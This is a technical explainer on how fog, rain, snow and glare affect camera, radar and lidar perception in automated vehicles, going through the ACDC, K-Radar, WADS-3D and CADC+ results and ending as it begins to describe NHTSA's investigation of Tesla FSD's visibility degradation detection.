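Each pixel in a camera sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, until it saturates. Glare from low sun, or from its reflection on a wet road, can saturate a whole region of the image. If a traffic light is in front of the sun, the lamp and the sky may both get the maximum value, and no software can separate them in that image. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the bright region but leaves the shadows black, so many automotive cameras combine several exposures. Light scattered inside the lens also lowers contrast in the rest of the image.

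### ACDC and segmentation in bad weather

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) tested how well segmentation networks, which here classify pixels instead of lidar points, cope with such images. The researchers drove through Switzerland in fog, rain and snow and at night, then drove the same routes in clear daylight and used GPS to match the images. The dataset has 4,006 labelled images, about 1,000 for each condition. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the degraded image, then used the clear image and the original video to label much of the rest. The score can therefore include a person whom fog has made unrecognisable.

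The image pairs do not give a before-and-after score, because only the bad-condition images have labels, as *BTSeg* (2023) notes. Researchers usually compare against scores on Cityscapes, a dataset of clear daytime street scenes with the same 19 classes. The table shows mIoU, the segmentation overlap score averaged over the classes. HRNet was a leading network in 2021, and SIFR is a method from October 2026.

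| Network | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | Cityscapes (clear) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| SIFR | Cityscapes (clear) | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

HRNet trained on the clear images of Cityscapes scored 80.4 on Cityscapes but only 35.3 across all of ACDC. Training on ACDC raised the ACDC score to 75.0, closing 88% of the gap, which suggests that most of the gap came from unfamiliar input. Training on simulated fog closed at most 13% of the corresponding gap for lidar detectors in dense fog. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because HRNet was trained on real images and the lidar detectors on simulated scans. Some of HRNet's original drop also came from differences in camera and streets between the datasets.

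HRNet was the best of four networks trained on ACDC, but it did worse than the older RefineNet (43.7) when both were trained only on clear-weather images. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to Cityscapes. Training HRNet on both datasets together gave 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images did not reduce its performance in clear weather.

*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) introduces SIFR, which learned segmentation from clear images alone and still beat the ACDC-trained HRNet in fog. The comparison is approximate because the scores may come from different parts of ACDC. SIFR takes its image features from two large pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and learns to suppress the components that vary most with weather and lighting. A survey, *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*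 (2025), attributes much of the field's recent progress to such pretrained models. These models learned from huge image collections that almost certainly included fog and snow, so bad weather is less new to SIFR than its clear-weather training set suggests.

Another approach adds unlabelled images of bad weather to the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, reached 75.7 on the ACDC test set this way, 1.9 points above the previous best among comparable methods. Within each image, their method takes patches that the network classifies with high confidence, such as road, and copies them over patches of the same class that it classifies with low confidence. It then trains the network to give the same answer for the original and altered images. The network confused sky with road less often in fog and snow, but night remained difficult. It scored only 77.4 for sky, although several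 older methods reach about 95. A mean over 19 classes can hide a weakness like this, and it gives walls and pedestrians equal weight.

Scores for individual classes also suggest where images lack the information a network needs. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of another network, DeepLabv3+, for each condition. For people, the copy trained on snow scored 78.2 in snow, while the copy trained on fog scored only 53.5 in fog. They suggest that distant people are small in the image and fog leaves them with little contrast. If so, the low score is partly due to lost information. The score for pavements was lowest in snow, at 70.9, probably because snow makes them look like the road.

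ACDC covers each condition separately. Its foggy images, for example, all come from daytime drives without rain or snow. *BTSeg* also uses a test set called ACG, which includes combinations such as rain at night.

### Radar in fog, rain and snow

Fog droplets are much smaller than radar's 4 mm wavelength. For such small particles, scattered power grows with the sixth power of the diameter, so a fog droplet 0.01 mm across scatters about a trillion times less than a raindrop 1 mm across. Fog has perhaps 100,000 times as many droplets as rain in the same volume, but this offsets very little of the difference. Droplets also absorb some of the energy, but more than 90% of the signal remains after a 60 m round trip through dense fog.

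Rain has a larger effect because its biggest drops are about as wide as the wavelength. In the standard engineering model, rain of 50 mm/h weakens a 77 GHz signal by roughly 19 decibels per kilometre. The echo from a car 30 m away then has about 77% of the power it would have in dry air, but at 150 m it has only 27%. The drops also reflect the signal, which adds clutter.

Wet snow is a problem mainly when it sticks to the radar's cover. Liquid water absorbs millimetre waves so strongly that a film half a millimetre thick removes more than 90% of the signal's power on the way out and again on the way back. Dry snow contains little liquid water, so it blocks much less. A radar can therefore work well in a cold snowstorm but fail in one at around 0 °C, when the snow on its cover starts to melt.

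The long wavelength also limits resolution. The narrowest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so a resolution of 1° requires an antenna about 22 cm wide. At 60 m, 1° spans about 1 m, so the back of a car covers only two resolution cells. A lidar with a horizontal spacing of 0.18° takes a measurement every 19 cm at that distance. A radar would need an antenna more than a metre wide to match it.

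Conventional automotive radar measures distance, speed and horizontal direction, but not height, so a stopped car and a bridge over the road can look much the same. Some driver-assistance systems have ignored many stationary echoes to prevent false braking, but this can also make them miss stopped cars. Radar signals also bounce off surfaces such as guardrails and produce ghost objects where there is nothing.

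4D radar measures vertical angle in addition to the three quantities that conventional radar measures, as *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024) explains. In *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) tested the value of height information by training two similar networks on 4D radar data, one of which ignored height. The network that used height reached an average precision of 47.4 for cars, and the other reached 40.1.

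### K-Radar

Paek and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, built the K-Radar dataset for such tests. It contains about 35,000 frames of 4D radar, lidar and camera data from 58 drives in clear and overcast weather, fog, rain, sleet, and light and heavy snow. Most radars keep only the strong echoes and output them as points. K-Radar stores the signal strength for every combination of distance, angle and speed. This preserves faint echoes, but the radar data takes up about 12 terabytes, compared with 0.6 for the lidar data.

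In the first results, the lidar detector's bird's-eye-view average precision (AP) fell from 56.6 in clear weather to 23.1 in sleet, while the radar detector's rose from 58.5 to 60.3. Sleet had frozen onto the front of the lidar. Radar's advantage was much smaller in later studies, which used a stricter test and a stronger lidar network.

The table combines results from *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) and *AW-MoE* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Both papers list the same scores for L4DR, an established lidar-radar system. The scores are AP for cars seen from above. A detection counts if the area shared by the predicted and real boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. "All" also includes overcast weather.

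| Sensors (system) | Clear | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (RTNH) | 35.8 | 44.8 | 30.2 | 34.5 | 63.9 | 55.1 | 36.0 |
| Lidar (RTNH) | 65.4 | 83.8 | 73.7 | 48.8 | 78.5 | 48.1 | 66.3 |
| Camera + radar (CRN) | 39.9 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 32.4 | 57.4 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| Lidar + radar (L4DR) | 76.8 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 80.9 | 53.8 | 77.5 |
| L4DR + camera, trained together | 77.0 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 59.9 | 81.1 | 53.2 | 77.8 |
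| L4DR + camera, with RAF | 82.0 | 93.9 | 82.6 | 63.0 | 88.5 | 60.4 | 82.0 |
| Lidar + radar, with AW-MoE | 82.8 | 96.3 | 85.3 | 75.0 | 94.7 | 66.4 | 84.2 |

Comparing systems within a column is safer than comparing weather conditions along a row, because the recording locations differ along with the weather. Almost every system does better in fog than in clear weather, although fog did not make cars easier to detect. All six foggy recordings come from mountain roads or the roadside, whereas most of the clear ones come from city streets, motorways and a university campus.

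Lidar does far better than radar in every condition except heavy snow, where radar scores 55.1 and lidar 48.1. L4DR combines both sensors but scores 53.8 in heavy snow, slightly below the radar network alone. It may have learned to rely on lidar because lidar is the better sensor in most of its training data. AW-MoE scores 66.4, which shows that combining the two sensors can work better than it does in L4DR.

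These scores cover only cars. Pedestrians usually reflect radar much more weakly, so the scores do not show how well any of these systems would detect someone crossing the road in heavy snow.

### When a camera makes detection worse

In the table, adding a camera to L4DR and training everything together changes the overall score by only 0.3 points, but this average combines gains and losses that depend on how clear the camera's view was. Park and colleagues sorted the 58 drives by camera view, which was clear in 21, partly covered in 28 and completely obscured in 9.

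| System | Clear view | Partly covered | Obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR + camera, trained together | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR + camera, with RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF + camera, trained together | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF + camera, with RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

An obscured camera lowered L4DR's score by about 3 points and that of 3D-LRF, another lidar-radar system, by about 13. The obscured camera provides no information about the road, but the network still combines its output with the usable lidar and radar data.

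RAF, short for Reliability-Aware Fusion, estimates how far to trust each part of the image. Nobody has labelled every pixel as reliable or unreliable, so Park and colleagues derive training targets from the other sensors:

1. They start with a trained lidar-radar detector and keep its feature-extracting layers fixed.
2. For each small volume of space with lidar or radar data, they find the matching place in the image and compare the features there. The comparison produces a similarity between 0 and 1.
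3. They train the comparison to give high values on clear images and low values on completely obscured ones. On partly covered images, it then gives high values in the clear regions and low values in the covered ones.
4. These values become the targets for a small network that predicts the reliability R of each part of the image from the camera data alone.
5. On the road, RAF multiplies the camera features by 0.2 + 0.8R before fusion. A fully reliable region keeps its full weight, one with R = 0.5 keeps 60%, and a useless one keeps 20%.

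Small errors in sensor alignment can pair a volume with the wrong pixel, so step 2 also searches a 5-by-5 neighbourhood and uses the best match.

Learned weights improved L4DR's score only when the network was trained with the targets. With the camera unweighted, L4DR scored 78.6. When Park and colleagues let a network learn its own weights, training it only to improve detection, the score fell to 76.4. With the targets it rose to 80.2, and adding the neighbourhood search brought it to 82.0.

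RAF helped L4DR most when the camera was partly covered. When the camera was completely obscured, RAF only brought the score back to about the level without a camera. RAF assesses only the camera's reliability, and Park and colleagues leave lidar and radar to future work. L4DR with RAF was also slower than the sensors, processing about four frames per second on their test computer, while K-Radar's lidar and radar each deliver ten.

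### Separate experts for each kind of weather

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a trained L4DR network on one kind of weather at a time. Each time, it improved in that weather and got worse in others. They concluded that different kinds of weather change a single network in conflicting ways, and that clear weather tends to dominate training because it supplies most of the data.

AW-MoE, a system by Lin and colleagues, is a mixture of experts, meaning a network with several specialised branches of which only some run on each input. It has one branch, or expert, for each of K-Radar's seven weather categories. A small network called the router estimates the probability of each category from the camera image and activates the expert for the most likely one. That expert then detects cars from the lidar and radar data. Rare weather provides too few examples to train an expert from scratch, so Lin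 and colleagues first trained one branch on all weather, copied it seven times and then specialised each copy for one category.

AW-MoE scored 84.2 overall, against 77.5 for L4DR. Some of this gain may come from AW-MoE's additional data augmentation and from its having more than twice as many parameters.

Sakaridis and colleagues found the opposite on ACDC. HRNet trained on all four conditions scored 75.0, while four HRNet experts, with the correct one chosen for every image, scored 70.9. The difference in training probably explains much of this. Each ACDC expert learned from only the 400 or so training images for its own condition, whereas AW-MoE's experts started with what the shared branch had learned from all weather. ACDC is also evenly balanced, so no condition could dominate. Different kinds of weather therefore don't always conflict in training, and separate experts seem to help mainly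 when they can share most of their training.

A system of experts also depends heavily on its router. Lin and colleagues' router identified the weather category correctly 99% of the time from camera images, but a version that used point clouds was right only 71% of the time. Using the point-cloud router lowered the score in fog from 96.3 to 22.9, far below the 89.7 that L4DR reaches without any experts. That router recognised only 12% of overcast frames, but the score on them stayed above 91, presumably because the clear-weather expert handles cloudy days well.

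### Weather without an expert

The router has no category for smoke, blowing sand or freezing drizzle. Its seven probabilities always add up to one, so it will choose an expert even when none is suitable. The fog result above shows how badly the wrong choice can turn out. Lin and colleagues tested ambiguous scenes that the router was likely to misclassify. Running the two most likely experts instead of one raised the overall score from 79.1 to 79.9. But these scenes belonged to the seven known categories, so the test does not cover new weather.

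Using a general all-weather network whenever the router is unsure might help, but only if the router's probabilities are low when its choice is likely to be wrong. A related test on ACDC is discouraging. Sakaridis and colleagues used a score that rewards low confidence in unrecognisable parts of an image, and DeepLabv3+ scored lower with its own confidence values (67.8) than when they assumed full confidence everywhere (70.0).

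Even common weather can be missing from a detector's training data. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* trained L4DR on K-Radar's clear weather and light snow and tested it in heavy snow, where it scored 30.6, compared with 53.8 when trained on all kinds of weather. A router trained without heavy snow would probably send these scenes to the light-snow expert. The label would be almost right, but the expert would not have been trained on scenes with so much of the lidar signal missing.

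DCDA, proposed in the same study, uses radar data to make the lidar features resemble those from clear weather, and can skip this step if the scene already looks clear. It does not need to identify the weather, so it treats unknown kinds the same way as known ones. DCDA scored 37.9 in the heavy-snow test, better than L4DR but well below what L4DR scores after training on heavy snow.

### Two sensors in one storm

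Suppose a camera and a radar each miss the car ahead 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it at the same time 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. Engineers value redundancy because independent failure rates multiply in this way.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that storms make up 1% of driving time. In a storm each sensor fails 50% of the time, and in other weather 0.5%. Each still fails about 1% of the time overall:

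0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.01

If the failures are independent within each kind of weather, the probability that both sensors fail is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025

Both sensors fail together once in 400, about 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates, and nearly all of these double failures happen in storms. The second sensor therefore cuts the overall failure rate by a factor of 4 instead of 100. If the same snow covers both sensors at the same moments, both fail about once in 200, and the second sensor only halves the rate.

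Bad weather can impair several sensors at once. Paek and colleagues photographed their car after five minutes of driving in heavy snow, which had covered the front camera, the lidar and the radar. The radar could still measure through the snow, but the camera and lidar lost most of their view ahead. In Park and colleagues' results, L4DR without a camera scored 59.0 on drives where the camera was obscured and 77.0 on drives where the view was clear. The weather that obscured the camera had probably degraded the lidar data too.

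K-Radar's scores may understate the problem. Annotators drew the boxes mainly from lidar data and used the radar and a dashboard camera when the lidar had lost an object. A car that none of these sensors recorded would get no box, so failing to detect it would not count as a miss.

Sensors with different physical weaknesses are more useful than additional sensors of the same kind. Position also matters, because a camera behind a wiped windscreen and a radar in the grille are less likely to fail together than two sensors on the same exposed surface. Paek and colleagues suggest fitting wipers to lidars, and heaters can help too. Safety depends on how likely the sensors are to fail together in each kind of weather, and developers cannot calculate this by multiplying each sensor's average failure rate over the year.

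### The case for cameras alone

Some developers use only cameras to perceive the road. The best known is Tesla, which removed radar from its cars. There are three main arguments for using only cameras.

One argument against combining sensors is that they can conflict. If the radar shows an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to decide which is right, and a wrong decision means needless braking or a crash. Park and colleagues' results partly support this argument, because adding a sensor did make detection worse. But the harmful sensor in their tests was the camera, and weighting it by reliability removed nearly all of the harm. Disagreement can also be useful, since it shows that at least one sensor may be wrong. A vehicle with only cameras has the same uncertainty about the road but no independent measurement to reveal it.

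Cost is a better argument for relying on cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, and each further type of sensor adds hardware, calibration, computing and parts that can break. A company can put cameras in millions of cars and collect examples of rare weather that a small fleet with expensive sensors would take years to encounter. ACDC shows how much such examples can help with unfamiliar input, but they cannot restore contrast that fog has removed. The cost argument is also weaker for robotaxis than for private cars, because a robotaxi can spread the price of a lidar over many paid trips.

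The third argument is that humans drive by sight, so cameras and good enough software should be sufficient. This is persuasive for clear weather. In fog, people also see badly, and safe drivers slow down. A camera-only car could do the same. If it can reliably detect obstacles only 30 m ahead, needs half a second to react and brakes on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it has to stay below about 54 km/h. On a motorway, driving that slowly may put it at risk from faster traffic behind, and in dense enough fog the only safe choice is not to drive. Radar can detect a car much farther away in the same fog, but that alone does not justify a higher speed, because the radar may miss a pedestrian or a fallen branch.

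K-Radar provides some evidence that extra sensors help. When Park and colleagues added lidar to CRN, the camera-radar system in the table, its overall score rose from 41.5 to 66.4, and its score in heavy snow rose from 40.4 to 49.1. Supporters of camera-only driving can fairly object that CRN was trained on about 17,000 frames, far fewer than a large fleet collects. More data could narrow the gap in clear weather and light rain. But in dense fog or with a covered lens, the missing information must come from another sensor, or the car must slow down or stop.

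## Snow datasets where detection scores rise with snowfall

In K-Radar, most detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, at least partly because the foggy drives were on different roads. Similarly, Yang and Bos, of Michigan Technological University, found that five lidar detectors scored higher as snowfall got heavier in two datasets. Experiments show that falling snow harms lidar, so something else must differ between the scans with light and heavy snow.

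### What falling snow does to a scan

A snowflake is large enough to return its own echo, which appears as a false point in the scan. In *DSOR*, Kurup and Bos (2021) found most of these points within about 20 m of the sensor. In one scan, recorded while snow fell at 1.5 cm per hour, the false points caused a simple detection program to miss two oncoming cars. Snow also weakens the echoes from objects, as fog does, and it can cover the sensor.

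*Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026) describes an experiment with a snow gun, a fixed target and a 905 nm lidar behind a transparent plastic cover. The number of lidar points on the target fell until snow blocked the cover completely. Doubling the flow to the snow gun made the visible area of the target shrink about 38% faster. Dry snow, made at about −15 °C, blocked the view sooner than wet snow, made at about −5 °C, although less of it stuck to the cover. The target stayed the same, so the losses must come from snow in the air and on the cover.

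*The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* also reports a shorter range and weaker echoes in snowfall. The effect appeared larger at 1550 nm than at 905 nm, the reverse of what Dreissig and colleagues report for heavy fog. One likely reason is that ice absorbs much more light at 1550 nm.

### Counting and removing snow points

Yang and Bos measured snowfall by counting the snow points in each scan. They found these points with two filters, the first of which was Kurup and Bos's DSOR. It works as follows:

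1. For each point, calculate the average distance to its nearest neighbours. Snow points tend to be isolated, so this distance is usually large.
2. Take the mean μ and standard deviation s of these averages over the whole scan, and set a basic threshold μ + c·s, where c is a constant.
3. Multiply the threshold by the point's distance from the sensor and by a second constant, because the points on real objects also spread out with distance.
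4. Remove the point if its average neighbour distance is above the result.

Kurup and Bos tested the snow filter DSOR on the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS), in which annotators labelled individual snow points. DSOR removed 95.6% of the snow points, but only 65.1% of the points it removed were snow. The rest included points on treetops, poles and power lines. An older filter, DROR, removed 91.9% of the snow points, and 71.5% of the points it removed were snow. *IDSOR* (2026) reports that DSOR deleted the signal towers entirely in a test at a railway level crossing.

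Yang and Bos's second filter, LIOR, counts a point as snow only if its echo is also weak. This should exclude many of DSOR's mistakes, but a thin, dark branch may still count as snow. CADC, the second dataset they used, has no labels for individual snow points (*LIORNet*, 2026), so nobody can check the counts there directly.

### Scores that rise with snowfall

For the first test, Yang and Bos built WADS-3D by drawing boxes around the cars in WADS scans. They tested five detectors trained on KITTI's clear-weather scans: PV-RCNN, PointPillars, Part-A², Voxel R-CNN and a version of SECOND. KITTI covers only the view ahead, so they turned each of 2,050 full-circle scans into two frames by rotating it, which gave 4,100 frames with 30,104 labelled cars. They sorted the frames by number of snow points, which ranged from 764 to 19,386, and divided them into bins with similar numbers of cars.

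The second test used CADC, a set of 7,000 labelled frames from 75 short drives around Waterloo, Ontario, described in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020). CADC's lidar has 32 channels, half as many as those in KITTI and WADS-3D, so Yang and Bos retrained the detectors on half of CADC with the snow points filtered out. They then tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

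AP rose with snowfall in both datasets, fairly steadily in WADS-3D and more erratically in CADC. Most of the gain came from higher recall, as the detectors missed fewer cars in the snowier bins. Filtering snow out of the test scans raised AP on WADS-3D by 6.72% on average, so the falling snow was hurting detection there, even though scores rose from the least to the most snowy bin. On CADC, filtering made almost no difference.

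Yang and Bos cite an argument that neural detectors can learn to ignore snow, which would make filters unnecessary, and consider the CADC result consistent with it. But they trained their detectors on filtered CADC scans, which left few snowflakes to learn from. A simpler explanation is that CADC scans contain too little snow to affect detection much, with at most 4,447 snow points per frame.

They then examined which properties of a car and its surroundings predicted whether a detector would find it. The best predictors were the number of lidar points on the car in CADC, and both points and distance in WADS-3D. Snowfall had almost no predictive value. However, the average number of points per car rose with snowfall, with a correlation of r = 0.820 in WADS-3D and 0.733 in CADC (1 would be a perfect straight-line increase). Echoes from cars also got stronger with snowfall in CADC (r = 0.694).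 Distance had no clear trend with snowfall in WADS-3D (r = −0.282), so the extra points there do not seem to come from cars being nearer.

### Could snow make cars easier to detect?

Yang and Bos suggest three ways snow could help. It may smooth bushes and road edges, so cars stand out more. Falling snowflakes close to a car may add points inside its box. Snow on the car may also change how it reflects light. Clean paint is partly mirror-like and sends much of a pulse that hits it at an angle away from the lidar, whereas snow scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor.

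A smoother background would not add points to a car, so the first idea does not explain the main finding. In *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), Yang and Bos tested the effect of snow lying on cars directly by comparing clean and snow-covered cars using four lidars. The snow-covered cars returned more points and stronger echoes, partly because the snow reflected better and partly because it made the cars larger.

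The increase in size is probably the smaller effect. Ten centimetres of snow on the roof of a car 1.5 m high adds about 7% to the area of its back. At 30 m, KITTI's lidar would record about 10 points more than the 140 or so it would record without snow, which is unlikely to make many missed cars detectable. Better reflection could matter more for distant cars and for surfaces at a steep angle to the beam, where many pulses would otherwise return nothing.

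Both effects depend on how much snow has settled on a car, which may differ from how hard it is snowing. A car parked for hours in light snow can carry more snow than one that has just left a garage in a blizzard. In CADC, 69% of the car labels are for parked cars. The proportion of parked cars in each bin could therefore affect the results as much as the snowfall does.

### How strong are the correlations?

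Yang and Bos calculated the correlations from bin averages. Their p-values match 10 bins for WADS-3D and 15 for CADC. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual cars, which makes a weak relationship look strong. If the bin averages had a standard deviation of 10 points and the cars within each bin had a standard deviation of 100, a correlation of 0.82 across bins would correspond to only about 0.08 across individual cars. The coefficient also measures only how closely the averages follow a line, not how many points each car gains.

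The p-values assume independent bins, but many of the 30,104 labels show the same car in successive scans. WADS comes in sequences of about 100 scans, so the 2,050 scans in WADS-3D may come from only about 20 sequences. One street full of parked cars could then affect several bins.

Missing labels could also produce the trend. As in K-Radar, a car the annotators could not find has no box and cannot count as a miss. If heavy snow hid many distant cars from them, the labeled cars would have more points on average, and recall would rise. This should matter less in CADC, where annotators also used camera images, but snow obscures cars in those too.

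All the findings concern cars. Pedestrians are smaller and seldom carry a thick layer of snow, so falling snow may make them harder to detect without the same offsetting effect. Yang and Bos left pedestrians out of WADS-3D because there were too few, and plan to study them later. CADC has almost 63,000 pedestrian labels, enough for at least a first test.

### Did the lidar settings change between drives?

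The number of snow points depends on the lidar as well as the weather. WADS-3D's lidar, an Ouster OS1-64, can take 512, 1,024 or 2,048 measurements per channel in each rotation. Changing from 1,024 to 2,048 roughly doubles the points on both the snow and each car. If some drives used the finer setting, their frames would fall into snowier bins and their cars would be easier to detect, even in identical weather.

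This cannot explain the trend in CADC, where Pitropov and colleagues used one lidar at 10 turns per second. WADS is less clear, because *Autonomy at the end of the Earth* (2020) reports that the first winter of Michigan Tech's recordings includes data from four different high-definition lidars. Kurup and Bos also describe WADS scans of roughly 200,000 points, but 64 channels with 2,048 measurements each give only 131,072 per turn. Some scans may therefore combine several lidars or come from a different one.

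Yang and Bos's snow counts also suggest that the WADS-3D scans varied in size. Snow made up between 0.69% and 28.34% of the points in each scan. The scan with the lowest share had at least 764 snow points, and so at least 110,000 points in total. The scan with the highest share had at most 19,386 snow points, and so at most about 68,000 in total. If the counts and percentages refer to the same points, the largest scans were at least 1.6 times the size of the smallest. For CADC, the same calculation gives about 21,000 points for both the lowest-share and highest-share scans.

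The variation in WADS-3D could come from a change in lidar settings or from differences in how much open sky the lidar faced, since pulses into the sky return no points. Sorting frames by the percentage of points that are snow would remove most of the effect of lidar settings. If detection scores still rose with snowfall, changes in resolution would be an unlikely cause.

### Pooling datasets and pairing drives

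An earlier study found the opposite trend. According to Yang and Bos, *Understanding LiDAR Performance for Autonomous Vehicles Under Snowfall Conditions* (Sun, Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50%. The study pooled four datasets, including CADC and WADS, recorded with different lidars. If one dataset supplied most of the heavy snow, comparing light and heavy snow also meant comparing different lidars, roads and labelling methods. Pooling can exaggerate or hide the harm from snow, depending on which lidar recorded the worst weather. The direction of the result agrees with the chamber experiment, but the 50% figure may partly reflect differences unrelated to snow.

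Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025), in *How Hard is Snow?*, reduced such differences by pairing each of 74 snowy CADC drives with a clear one. They chose from more than 400 recordings made on clear winter days with the same vehicle that had recorded CADC, and looked for drives on the same road, preferably in the same lane and direction. For 21 of the snowy drives there was no close match, so they chose clear drives in similar surroundings or with similar road users. The resulting dataset, CADC+, largely controls for sensor, region, season and road type. Pairing cannot reproduce the same traffic, and vehicles tended to move faster in clear weather.

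They trained the VoxelNeXt detector on clear scans, on snowy scans and on snowy scans cleaned by a filter, using the same amount of data each time. The table shows AP for cars. Humans labelled every tenth training frame, and an earlier version of the model labelled the rest.

| Training scans | Tested in snow | Tested in clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Snowy | 70.8 | 73.1 |
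| Snowy, filtered with DROR | 69.6 | 71.3 |
| Snowy, filtered with LiSnowNet | 70.4 | 72.7 |

Both the clear-trained and the snow-trained detector did worse in snow than in clear weather. Training on scans with the snow filtered out gave lower scores than training on unfiltered scans, even when the test was in clear weather. A filter deletes some real points and can't restore the parts of a car that the snow blocked, so the filtered scans were a poor substitute for clear ones.

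CADC+ compares snow with clear weather, while Yang and Bos compare heavy snow with light snow, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But CADC+ raises doubt about the explanation that snow on cars adds points. Tang and colleagues found almost the same distribution of points per car in snowy and clear drives. If snow on cars added many points, the snowy drives should have had more. Falling snow may have removed about as many points as the snow on the cars added, or cars may have carried old snow on the clear days too. A difference of a few per cent could also be hard to see in the distributions, which run from 1 to 1,000 points on a logarithmic scale.

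### Two kinds of uncertainty

Tang and colleagues conclude that snow adds both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, and training on more similar examples doesn't remove it. If snow leaves only two points on a car, for example, they could equally well belong to a post. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more training data can reduce it. A snow-covered car with a hundred points may be hard to detect only because the detector wasn't trained on any. Aleatoric uncertainty corresponds closely to information loss, and epistemic uncertainty to unfamiliar input.

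One way to separate them is to train several models and compare their answers. Suppose each model gives a probability p that a patch of road contains a car. Its uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is 1 bit at p = 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The entropy of the models' average probability is the total uncertainty, and the average of their separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part. The difference between the two is due to disagreement between the models and estimates the epistemic part.

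If every model predicts 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half the models predict 95% and half predict 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each model's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits are epistemic. This split is only an estimate, because models trained on the same data can all be confidently wrong.

Tang and colleagues drew their conclusion from how the training data changed the scores, without calculating these entropies. The detector trained on clear weather scored 6.6 points lower in snow than in clear weather. Training on snow recovered 2.9 of these points, or 44%, which is evidence that part of the drop is epistemic. The other 3.7 points are a rough estimate of the aleatoric part, but they also include any remaining differences between the paired drives.

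The detector scored best in snow when its training data was about 75% snowy and 25% clear. With an even split, it scored close to its best in both snow and clear weather. For a company expanding into a snowy city, this suggests adding snow scans to its existing clear-weather scans.

### A trend that reverses

A confounder is a factor that affects the result and also varies with the condition under study. The table below uses invented numbers to show how one confounder, the number of points per car, could make snow appear to improve detection even though snow makes detection worse.

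| Cars | Detected in light snow | Detected in heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Few lidar points | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Many lidar points | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| All | 590 of 1,000 (59%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Overall recall rises from 59% in light snow to 80% in heavy snow, yet it falls both for cars with many points and for cars with few. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens because 80% of the cars in heavy snow have many points, compared with 20% in light snow. If heavy snow had the same mix of cars as light snow, recall would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%, which is 9 percentage points lower than in light snow.

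Whether to correct for point count depends on why the cars in heavy snow have more points. If those drives happened to pass closer to parked cars, the correction is right, and snow reduces recall. If snow lying on the cars produced the extra points, they are part of the effect of snow, and correcting for them would remove a real benefit. Yang and Bos call the point count a confounding variable, but they favor the explanation that snow raises it, which would make it a mediator, a step between snow and recall.

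Grouping cars by point count can also hide the harm that snow does to detection. If falling snow removes enough points from a car to move it from the upper group to the lower one, a comparison within each group treats it as if it had always been hard to detect. It is safer to group cars by properties that snow does not change, such as distance, orientation and whether they are parked.

An independent measure of snowfall would help too. *LIORNet* uses original recordings made under official heavy-snow warnings, under milder advisories and in ordinary snow, so the categories did not depend on the lidar. More data is also becoming available, including a Finnish dataset with 221,000 boxes on more than 5,000 lidar scans, announced in *Release of Snowy Scenes* (Aksoy, August 2026).

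CADC+ allows a test of whether roads and traffic explain the trend. Researchers could sort the snowy drives by snowfall and score a detector on the clear-weather drive paired with each one. If the clear drives paired with heavy snow also get higher scores, roads and traffic explain at least part of the trend. If the clear-weather scores stay level while the snowy ones rise, something that changes with the snowfall, such as the layer of snow on the cars, becomes a more likely cause.

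## Tesla's degradation detection and the US crash investigation

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine crashes in which Tesla cars met sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions with the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software engaged. Crash investigators rarely have a comparison like the one Tang and colleagues made between snowy and clear drives, which helps separate the effect of weather from that of roads and traffic.

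NHTSA is investigating an alleged defect in FSD's degradation detection, the software that should detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. The agency has not concluded that the defect exists. Its requests to Tesla are still useful because they detail the information needed to evaluate such software.

### From four crashes to nine

In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and using cameras alone. It developed degradation detection for this camera-only approach and delivered it to new and existing cars in a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation.

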